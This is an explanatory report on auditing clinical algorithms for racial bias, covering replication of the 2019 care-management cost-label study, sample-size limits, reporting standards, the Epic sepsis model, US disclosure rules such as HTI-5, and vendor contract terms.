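The decision also determines which errors matter most. Obermeyer and colleagues prioritise calibration for care-management programmes, but they look first at missed cases in an emergency department, where a first assessment is quick and a missed heart attack can be fatal. At one academic medical centre, they asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then searched the records for them. The existing triage tool caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients,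 though the playbook gives no figures.

No single outcome is free of bias, so the playbook recommends repeating the plot with several outcomes. If a hospital has no race data, the playbook suggests estimating race from surnames and addresses, which works better for group averages than for individual patients.

### Running the early steps on the 2019 data

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* was published with its code and a synthetic copy of the data because the hospital's records could not be released. The copy was made with synthpop, an R package that creates artificial patients one variable at a time, drawing each value from a model of how that variable depends on the ones already filled in.

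The file has 160 columns and 48,784 rows, 43,202 for White patients and 5,582 for Black patients. Middlebury's *Replication Study* (2024), an exercise for a college machine-learning course, gives the few lines of Python that load it.

| Step | Columns | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the label with the outcome | `cost_t`, `gagne_sum_t`, `race` | Average cost by race at each number of chronic conditions |
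| Plot the outcome | `risk_score_t`, `gagne_sum_t`, `race` | Average number of conditions by race at each percentile of the score |
| Check the cut-off | `risk_score_t`, `race` | Black share of patients above the 97th percentile |
| Count missed cases | `risk_score_t`, `gagne_sum_t`, `race` | Share of patients with at least three conditions who fall below the cut-off, by race |
| Try another label | `gagne_sum_t` or `cost_avoidable_t` | The same figures for a model trained on the new label |

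For the cost comparison, the exercise uses the model

log(cost) ≈ w × Black + c + (a polynomial in the number of conditions),

where Black is 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients. A Black patient's typical cost is then e^w times that of a White patient with as many conditions. Gilbert (2024), in *Replication Study*, found w = −0.267, so Black patients' costs were about 77% of White patients'. Another replication (2025), published under the initials PB, got 81% from the same file.

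The difference probably comes mostly from missing data. PB deleted every row with a missing value, which left only 6,911 rows. Many columns hold laboratory results, which exist only if a doctor ordered the test. The remaining patients were sicker. About 10% had more than five conditions, compared with under 5% in the full file. An auditor who cleans data this way discards many of the people who got the least care. Both replications also left out patients with no costs, because zero has no logarithm.

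Published code reveals choices such as which patients a model was fitted to. Gilbert's text describes the 77% as a result for patients with five or fewer conditions, but the code fitted the model to everyone with any costs.

The code also clarifies the 2019 simulation that raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off to 46.5%. Hongsup Shin (2024) reports that the Austin ML Journal Club found the paper's description hard to follow until it read the code. In Shin's Python translation, the program goes through the Black patients below the cut-off, starting with the highest score. Whenever one has more conditions than the healthiest White patient still above the cut-off, the two swap places. That White patient may have a score far above the cut-off, so this method allows more swaps than comparing only patients near the cut-off would.

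Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, used the file to measure how often sicker patients have low costs. They split the patients at the 55th percentile, the programme's screening threshold, once by cost and once by number of conditions. Of the patients in the high group for conditions, 38% were in the low group for cost. They did not compare this rate by race, but anyone with the file can.

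Readers can also experiment with labels and inputs, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did when they trained new cost models with and without past spending. The released columns are enough to build simpler models. Guerdan and colleagues write that the 2019 team did not release the inputs needed to retrain an algorithm, which is true of the commercial product because it used detailed insurance claims.

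### What only the real records would show

Reproducing the paper's results from the synthetic file confirms that the analysis works as described, but it is not independent evidence of bias because the file's patterns come from the same hospital's records. The manufacturer's replication on its national data is much stronger evidence. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) used a public survey that represents the whole US population. Among the tenth of patients with the highest costs, Black patients were in worse health than White patients, and care-management models trained on the survey inherited the bias.

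Synthetic data seem to preserve simple statistics well. When Guerdan and colleagues ran synthpop again on the synthetic file, their error rates changed by no more than about one percentage point. Kapar, Günther and colleagues, in *Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?*, used synthetic data to reproduce the findings of several epidemiological studies. But success in one task does not guarantee success in another. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) separately analyses when synthetic data are suitable for sharing private data, enlarging a training set and making statistical estimates more precise.

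Some questions can only be answered with the hospital's own records. The file contains only Black and White patients, so it can't show how the algorithm treated Hispanic or Asian patients. Because the patients in the file are artificial, nobody can check their recorded race or look for diagnoses that doctors missed. The file also doesn't show how the commercial software turned a predicted cost into a risk score.

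### Small groups

Suppose an algorithm flags 40 of 50 ill Black patients, a sensitivity of 80%. The usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/50) = 0.80 ± 0.11,

so the data are compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 69% to 91%. If the algorithm also flags 450 of 500 ill White patients, or 90%, the gap is 10 points, with an interval from about −1 to 21. An auditor could truthfully report no statistically significant difference, although the algorithm might be missing three times as large a share of ill Black patients as of ill White patients.

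Halving the margin of error takes four times as many ill patients. The last column below assumes that 12% of patients are Black and that 10% of them have the illness.

| Ill Black patients | Margin of error at 80% sensitivity | Patients of all races needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | About 4,200 |
| 200 | 5.5 points | About 16,700 |
| 800 | 2.8 points | About 66,700 |

Dividing the groups further widens the margin of error. If half of the 50 ill Black patients are women, the margin for Black women is about 16 points.

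Hospitals can combine several years of records or pool their results. To pool results, each hospital would need to publish only the number of ill patients and the number flagged, by race, so that others could add up the counts. But pooling can hide a local fault, such as one hospital's inaccurate oximeters, so each hospital's counts should stay public.

The plot of illness against score includes every patient, while sensitivity counts only the ill ones, so a racial gap may show up in the plot first. For any measure, the confidence interval for the gap matters more than whether the gap is statistically significant.

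### Reporting standards and preregistration

The 2019 team published its method in detail but did not name the product, so a hospital could not learn from the paper whether its own software was at fault. When Scientific American asked eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries about the results, all declined to comment. An audit should name the product, its version, the cut-off and the dates, and give the number of patients in each group.

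Several checklists set out what a medical AI paper should report:

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) has 27 items for papers that build or test prediction models. It asks whether researchers assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups, what they did about fairness, and how well the model performed in key subgroups, with confidence intervals.
- TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts the checklist to language models. It asks for details such as the model's version and the prompts, which others need to repeat a counterfactual audit, and it expects authors to discuss fairness.
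- CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. They cover the version of the AI, how staff used its output and what errors it made, but none specifically asks for results by race.

The TRIPOD+AI item on how researchers assessed the outcome is the most useful for finding racial bias, because it could expose undertesting or a biased proxy. But TRIPOD+AI only sets standards for reporting, so a developer could follow every item and still build a model that predicts cost rather than health needs.

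Compliance has been poor. In 2022 Deborah Plana and colleagues reviewed 41 randomised trials of machine-learning tools and found that none met every CONSORT-AI item, though some of the trials predate the checklist. Only 11 reported participants' race or ethnicity, and 38 did not analyse the tool's errors. In the same year, Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues found that the typical paper on a machine-learning prediction model met 39% of the items in the original TRIPOD. Those papers date from 2018 and 2019, so they do not show how well researchers follow the newer version.

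Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before seeing the results. It matters for bias audits because an auditor can choose from many comparisons. With five outcomes and four cut-offs, there are 20 possible comparisons between Black and White patients. If the algorithm treated both groups alike and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one falsely significant difference at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An auditor looking for bias could report only that one, and a manufacturer could report only a cut-off at which a real gap is small. A public plan makes both kinds of selection easier to spot. It offers less protection when the audit uses old records, because the auditor may have explored them before writing the plan.

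A plan can also state in advance which differences in decisions would be medically justified. Otherwise, researchers could invent a medical reason for a gap after finding it. FairMedAgent, the testing software that Bellibatlu and colleagues released in 2026, lists the justified differences for each patient characteristic and type of decision. They also asked a doctor who was not an author to review the range of acceptable decisions for each case.

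### Testing closed products from outside

Outsiders can study a closed product by sending it invented cases, as researchers do with language models, or by persuading its maker to repeat an analysis, as the 2019 team did. A hospital that uses the product can also validate it externally by comparing the product's scores with its own patients' outcomes.

The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic, a large US supplier of health record software. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the one with sepsis 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83% in its own documents. At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

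Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed the model's definition of sepsis and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

The study's main results combine patients of all races, so they are evidence that a vendor's figures can mislead, not that the model was racially biased. The hospital could use the same records to check for racial bias. If 12% of the sepsis cases were in Black patients, it could estimate the model's sensitivity for them to within about 5 percentage points.

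### Testing again after deployment

An audit done before launch can go out of date because the patients change, the maker updates the software, and the algorithm's own decisions start to affect the records.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for this last effect in the synthetic data. Among patients in the low-illness group, 37% had high costs overall, compared with 64% of those enrolled in the care-management programme. Enrolled patients may have cost more because they saw nurses and doctors more often. The comparison is weak, because the hospital enrolled only 452 of the patients in the file and tended to choose those with high predicted costs, who would probably have cost more anyway.

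The 2019 team checked whether the programme affected Black and White patients differently and found no sign that it did. Another programme might affect them differently, so an auditor should record who received extra care and analyse those patients separately. Otherwise, a developer who retrains the model on the new records could mistake the programme's effects for signs of need.

Hospitals may not know which algorithms they use. Obermeyer and colleagues advise them to keep a list, put a senior manager in charge of it and audit the tools regularly. To find these tools, they suggest searching hospital databases for column names containing words such as "score", "risk" or "predict".

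### Who does the testing

Universities and hospitals are doing much of the open testing in 2026. Doctors and researchers in English intensive care units tested oximeters on patients with different skin tones, and several academic teams audited language models. The FairMedAgent team includes researchers from two American universities and two in India.

Hospitals also test the products they use, but less often for bias than for accuracy. In a 2023 survey that Paige Nong and colleagues analysed, 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local patients, and 44% had checked them for bias. A hospital without data scientists may have to rely on the vendor.

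In *JAMA*, Nigam Shah and colleagues have proposed a national network of laboratories to test health AI. These laboratories could pool enough patients to measure gaps in small groups, but they would need to be independent of the companies whose products they test and of hospitals with a financial interest in those products.

### Why medical leaderboards miss racial gaps

Public leaderboards such as MedHELM, MedS-Bench and DRAGON rank models by how well they perform clinical tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that these tests were not designed to detect demographic differences in a model's behavior.

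An average score, like a single F1 score, can hide a difference in accuracy between racial groups. If a test has 900 cases from White patients and 100 from Black patients, a model that gets 80% right in both groups will tie on the leaderboard with one that gets 83% right for White patients and 53% right for Black patients.

Reporting scores by race would expose that gap if enough cases recorded race. It could still miss unequal treatment when a question has more than one acceptable answer. If either of two painkillers is reasonable, a model that always gives the weaker one to Black patients and the stronger one to White patients would get full marks for both groups. FairMedAgent has a measure for differences among acceptable answers, but its developers have not yet used it to compare patients of different races.

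## What makers must disclose to hospitals and regulators

A hospital that wants a tool's accuracy figures by race usually has to get them from the company that sells it. US law has required companies to publish very little of this information. The main federal rule requiring makers of health record software to tell hospitals about fairness ends on December 28, 2026.

### How many makers report race

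In the United States, companies usually need authorisation from the FDA before they can sell an AI tool that counts as a medical device. The agency publishes a short summary of the evidence for each tool it authorises. In 2024 Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the summaries for 692 AI devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6%, about 25, gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. In 2025 John Lin and colleagues reviewed 691 devices authorised by July 2023 and found no demographic information for 95.5% of them. Nearly half of the summaries did not describe the study's design.

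The share of devices with results by race can't be higher than 3.6% and may be lower, because a summary can list the participants' races and still give one accuracy figure for everybody. These reviews are also dated and cover little more than half of the FDA's list of AI devices, which had passed 1,200 by the summer of 2025.

Academic papers have done better, but their reporting is still poor. In 2020 Selen Bozkurt and colleagues examined 164 studies that used health records to build machine-learning models, and 64% did not report patients' race or ethnicity.

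In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance recommending that makers of AI devices test performance in demographic subgroups and summarise the results for users. Like the agency's draft on oximeters, it would not bind makers even once final.

### The 31 source attributes

Many hospital algorithms never go through FDA review. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. Sepsis alerts and readmission scores often come built into health record software, which is overseen by a different agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services.

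ONC runs a certification programme for this software. The programme is voluntary for companies, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare payment programmes. ONC (2025) reports that 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had a certified system in 2021. A certification requirement therefore reaches almost every US hospital.

From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. ONC called them source attributes, and many people called the set a "model card". According to AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, hospitals were meant to use them to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Eleven of the attributes concerned fairness, bias or the demographic make-up of the data.

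| Group of attributes | Number | On race or fairness | What those asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and output | 4 | 0 | |
| Intended use and users | 4 | 0 | |
| Cautions and known risks | 2 | 0 | |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | 2 | Whether race or other demographic facts are inputs, and how representative the training patients were |
| Fairness during development | 2 | 2 | What the developer did to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
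| External validation | 4 | 2 | Where anyone had assessed fairness, and the demographic make-up of those patients |
| Performance figures | 5 | 2 | Fairness in data like the training data, and in data from elsewhere |
| Monitoring | 4 | 2 | How the developer tracks fairness over time, and results from local data |
| Updates | 2 | 1 | How often the developer corrects problems with validity or fairness |

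Developers also had to manage these tools' risks, including unfairness. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that they had to disclose their risk management publicly. The attributes themselves went to the software's users, so outside researchers and patients had no right to see them.

The rule also let a developer that had done no external validation mark the external validation attributes as unavailable. ONC did not prescribe a measure of fairness, so a company could choose the one that made its product look best. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers had to supply the information only for tools they provided as part of their certified software. For a tool bought elsewhere, hospital staff could enter the attributes in the software, but the hospital had to obtain them.

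### Would the attributes have exposed the cost label?

If the maker of the care-management algorithm had filled in all 31 attributes, it could have truthfully stated that race was not an input and, for fairness, that predicted costs matched actual costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Those answers would have reassured a hospital.

The most useful attribute would have been the description of the tool's output, which has no obvious connection to race. A hospital could have learned what it needed to know from "total medical spending next year" but not from "risk of complex health needs." ONC did not explicitly ask for the label, meaning the outcome the tool was trained to predict. This was a serious omission, since asking for it would have added only one line to the form.

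The attributes were better suited to revealing other faults. A hospital could have used them to see at once that a formula used race or that the training data included very few Black patients.

### Why the department withdrew the requirement

In December 2025 ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven. One revision would remove the model card requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives two of ONC's reasons: nobody had demonstrated that the cards were clinically useful, and removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

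The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on October 28, 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as much less sweeping than the proposal. ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept the other 39, but it did not scale back the proposed AI changes. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, the rule removed the display of source attributes, the developers' duty to keep them up to date, and the requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools.

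GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, gives December 28, 2026 as the effective date, with a few provisions starting on January 1, 2027. ONC revised the criterion on decision support instead of deleting it, so certified software must still support such tools but no longer has to explain the predictive ones.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the reasons ONC gave in the final rule for removing the cards: clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and responsibility for the safety of algorithms lies with the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers are the hospital teams that buy, approve and monitor software.

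That objection seems right. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study how a company validated a sepsis alert, and probably shouldn't need to. Somebody at the hospital should have studied it before switching the alert on. ONC's evidence about clinicians is therefore a poor measure of whether the cards were useful. ONC had also encouraged the wrong readers. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their leaders and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" Hospitals then had less than two years to build the attributes into their purchasing before ONC decided to drop them.

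The appeal to the FDA is also weak, because many of these tools fall outside its review. The exemption from review assumes that doctors can check the basis for a tool's advice, and the source attributes gave them one way to do so.

### What the savings figure covers

The department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. Pennic reports that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million every year from 2027 onwards, discounted at 7%. A constant saving that lasts forever is worth the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, so

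$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion.

The estimate covers the entire rule, including the 14 criteria unrelated to AI model cards, so it is not the cost of the source attributes alone.

It also counts savings to software developers. If hospitals now have to gather the same facts one by one, part of the cost moves to them. The $108.1 million comes to at most $18,000 per year for each of the more than 6,000 US hospitals, which would not pay for one analyst. It is much cheaper for a developer to write one description of its tool and send it to every customer than for every customer to investigate the tool.

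The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations in the rule but was still evaluating the details. Its statement did not mention the AI provisions.

### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the health department issued a rule that explicitly applied this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers printed formulas as well as AI models.

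Since May 2025, hospitals, insurers and other organisations covered by the rule have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The old kidney equation and the childbirth calculator are clear examples of such tools.

The search will miss many of the other documented cases. The care-management algorithm did not use race, and neither does a score that uses a misleading oximeter reading. The general ban on discrimination still covers such tools, but this part of the rule does not require a search for them. The department also said that this part does not cover tools for purely administrative work such as patient scheduling, so it excludes predictive overbooking.

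The duty is on the organisation that uses the tool, which may know much less about it than the company that made it. The department said that when it decides whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it might consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as intended, and what the developer had told it about possible discrimination. The source attributes would have given hospitals that information about discrimination. Without them, a hospital will find it harder to spot a biased tool and can more easily argue that it could not have known about the bias.

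The rule on decision tools was still in place in late 2026, and ONC relied on it to justify HTI-5, but enforcement is more doubtful. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, which applies when a practice harms one group more than another without intent to discriminate. Nearly all the documented cases of algorithmic bias in health care are of this kind.

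### State laws

Some states have their own rules, which differ on whether intent matters. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. A company that deliberately left race out of its model would face little risk under this law. In 2019, New York's regulators took the opposite view of UnitedHealth's algorithm, that discriminatory results are unlawful even if unintended.

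A narrower California law, in effect since January 2025, covers health insurers. An insurer that uses an algorithm to review whether care is medically necessary must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and cannot rely only on data about groups. Only a licensed professional may deny care on medical grounds. The law also bars discrimination through the tool and lets the state inspect it. It doesn't cover the scores hospitals use for triage or care management.

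Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, covering developers and users of AI for important decisions, including those about health care, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect. A December 2025 executive order also directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A hospital group operating in several states cannot rely on any one of these laws for the information it needs.

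### The European Union's AI Act

The EU, by contrast, puts most of the duties on the maker. The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an independent safety assessment or if it is used for emergency triage. Makers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. They must also give users instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. This is close to what the source attributes did, but the Act adds legal penalties and independent assessment for devices.

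The Act also lets makers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. But a developer in a country such as Denmark, where hospitals don't record race, may still have no data to test with.

These duties do not yet bind makers of medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028. Until they start, there is no evidence of whether they reduce bias.

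### Trade secrets and small hospitals

Companies often say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. That is a reasonable worry about code or weights, but the source attributes included neither. A competitor could not copy a sepsis model by learning that it misses 10% more cases in Black patients than in White ones. The company might lose sales, but hospitals have good reason to want the figure when deciding whether to buy the model.

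A better argument against the cards is that companies wrote them about their own products. Mandatory disclosure works best when somebody can check it. Epic published much higher accuracy for its sepsis model than researchers in Michigan measured, and a hospital that trusted a card with similar figures might have skipped its own test.

Even a well-staffed hospital is in a poor position to do all the checking itself. Suppose a hospital has 300 sepsis cases a year, 36 of them in Black patients, and a model catches 80% of those 36. The 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so after a year the hospital could not distinguish 80% from the 90% it might see in White patients. If the vendor has 100 such customers and can collect their results, after one year it would have data on 3,600 Black patients with sepsis, as many as a single hospital would see in a century, and its margin of error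 would be about 1.3 points.

*HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the health care sector asked HHS for help evaluating AI tools. Four months later, HHS finished removing one of the few sources of information that hospitals had to evaluate these tools.

On balance, keeping a shorter card seems better than having none. ONC could have cut the attributes that few people use, kept the training data, the accuracy by race and the monitoring plan, and added the label. That would also have partly addressed the complaint about cost.

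### What a hospital can require by contract

Hospitals can still ask for the same information before they buy, even though the federal requirement is gone. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with each update of the model. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026, JMIR AI) offers a broader plan for hospital leaders. It recommends that they set up oversight before deploying a tool, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. The article assigns these decisions to specific leaders and includes a pre-purchase checklist, sample contract clauses and criteria for when to keep race or ancestry in a model.

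In a viewpoint article, Runquist presents the plan as a way to apply existing frameworks but does not test whether such contracts reduce bias. Runquist acknowledges that most of the article's evidence concerns bias against Black patients. The documented cases suggest which terms would matter most in a negotiation.

| What the vendor agrees to | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|
| Name the recorded outcome that the model predicts | A cost label in place of illness, as in the care-management score |
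| List every input, including race | A race multiplier, as in the 2009 kidney equation |
| Explain how it labelled patients who never had the test | Untested patients counted as healthy |
| Report missed cases and calibration by race at the cut-off the hospital will use | Lower sensitivity for one group, as in the skin cancer models |
| Let the hospital export every patient's score and publish its own audit | Accuracy below the vendor's figures, as with Epic's sepsis model |
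| Give notice of each new version, with new results | A change in behaviour after the hospital's last audit |

The right to export scores may be the most valuable of these, because a vendor can answer the other questions vaguely. A hospital that has the scores can compare them with its own patients' outcomes instead of relying on the vendor's claims. It can also pool its counts with those of other hospitals when its own are too small to be reliable.

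Hospitals should also record what their staff do with a tool's advice. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians then reviewed the rest and approved 58% of them, which raised the overall figure to 84%. The public learned this only because the government had kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them. A hospital that logged each override with the patient's race could check whether the AI's mistakes affected Black patients more, and whether its staff corrected them equally often for all patients.

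Contracts are a weaker tool than a federal rule. A large hospital group can refuse to buy from a vendor that rejects its terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the standard agreement, particularly when the predictive tool comes with record software it already uses. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and safety-net systems. If those hospitals serve more Black patients than average, the patients with the most to lose from a biased tool will be in the hospitals least able to negotiate over it. Buying jointly would give such hospitals more bargaining power.

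Information that a vendor discloses under contract may stay confidential. A hospital could learn that a tool misses more illness in Black patients, decline to buy it, and be unable to warn the next customer. A clause that lets the hospital publish its findings would prevent this, and would hurt the vendor only if the findings were bad.
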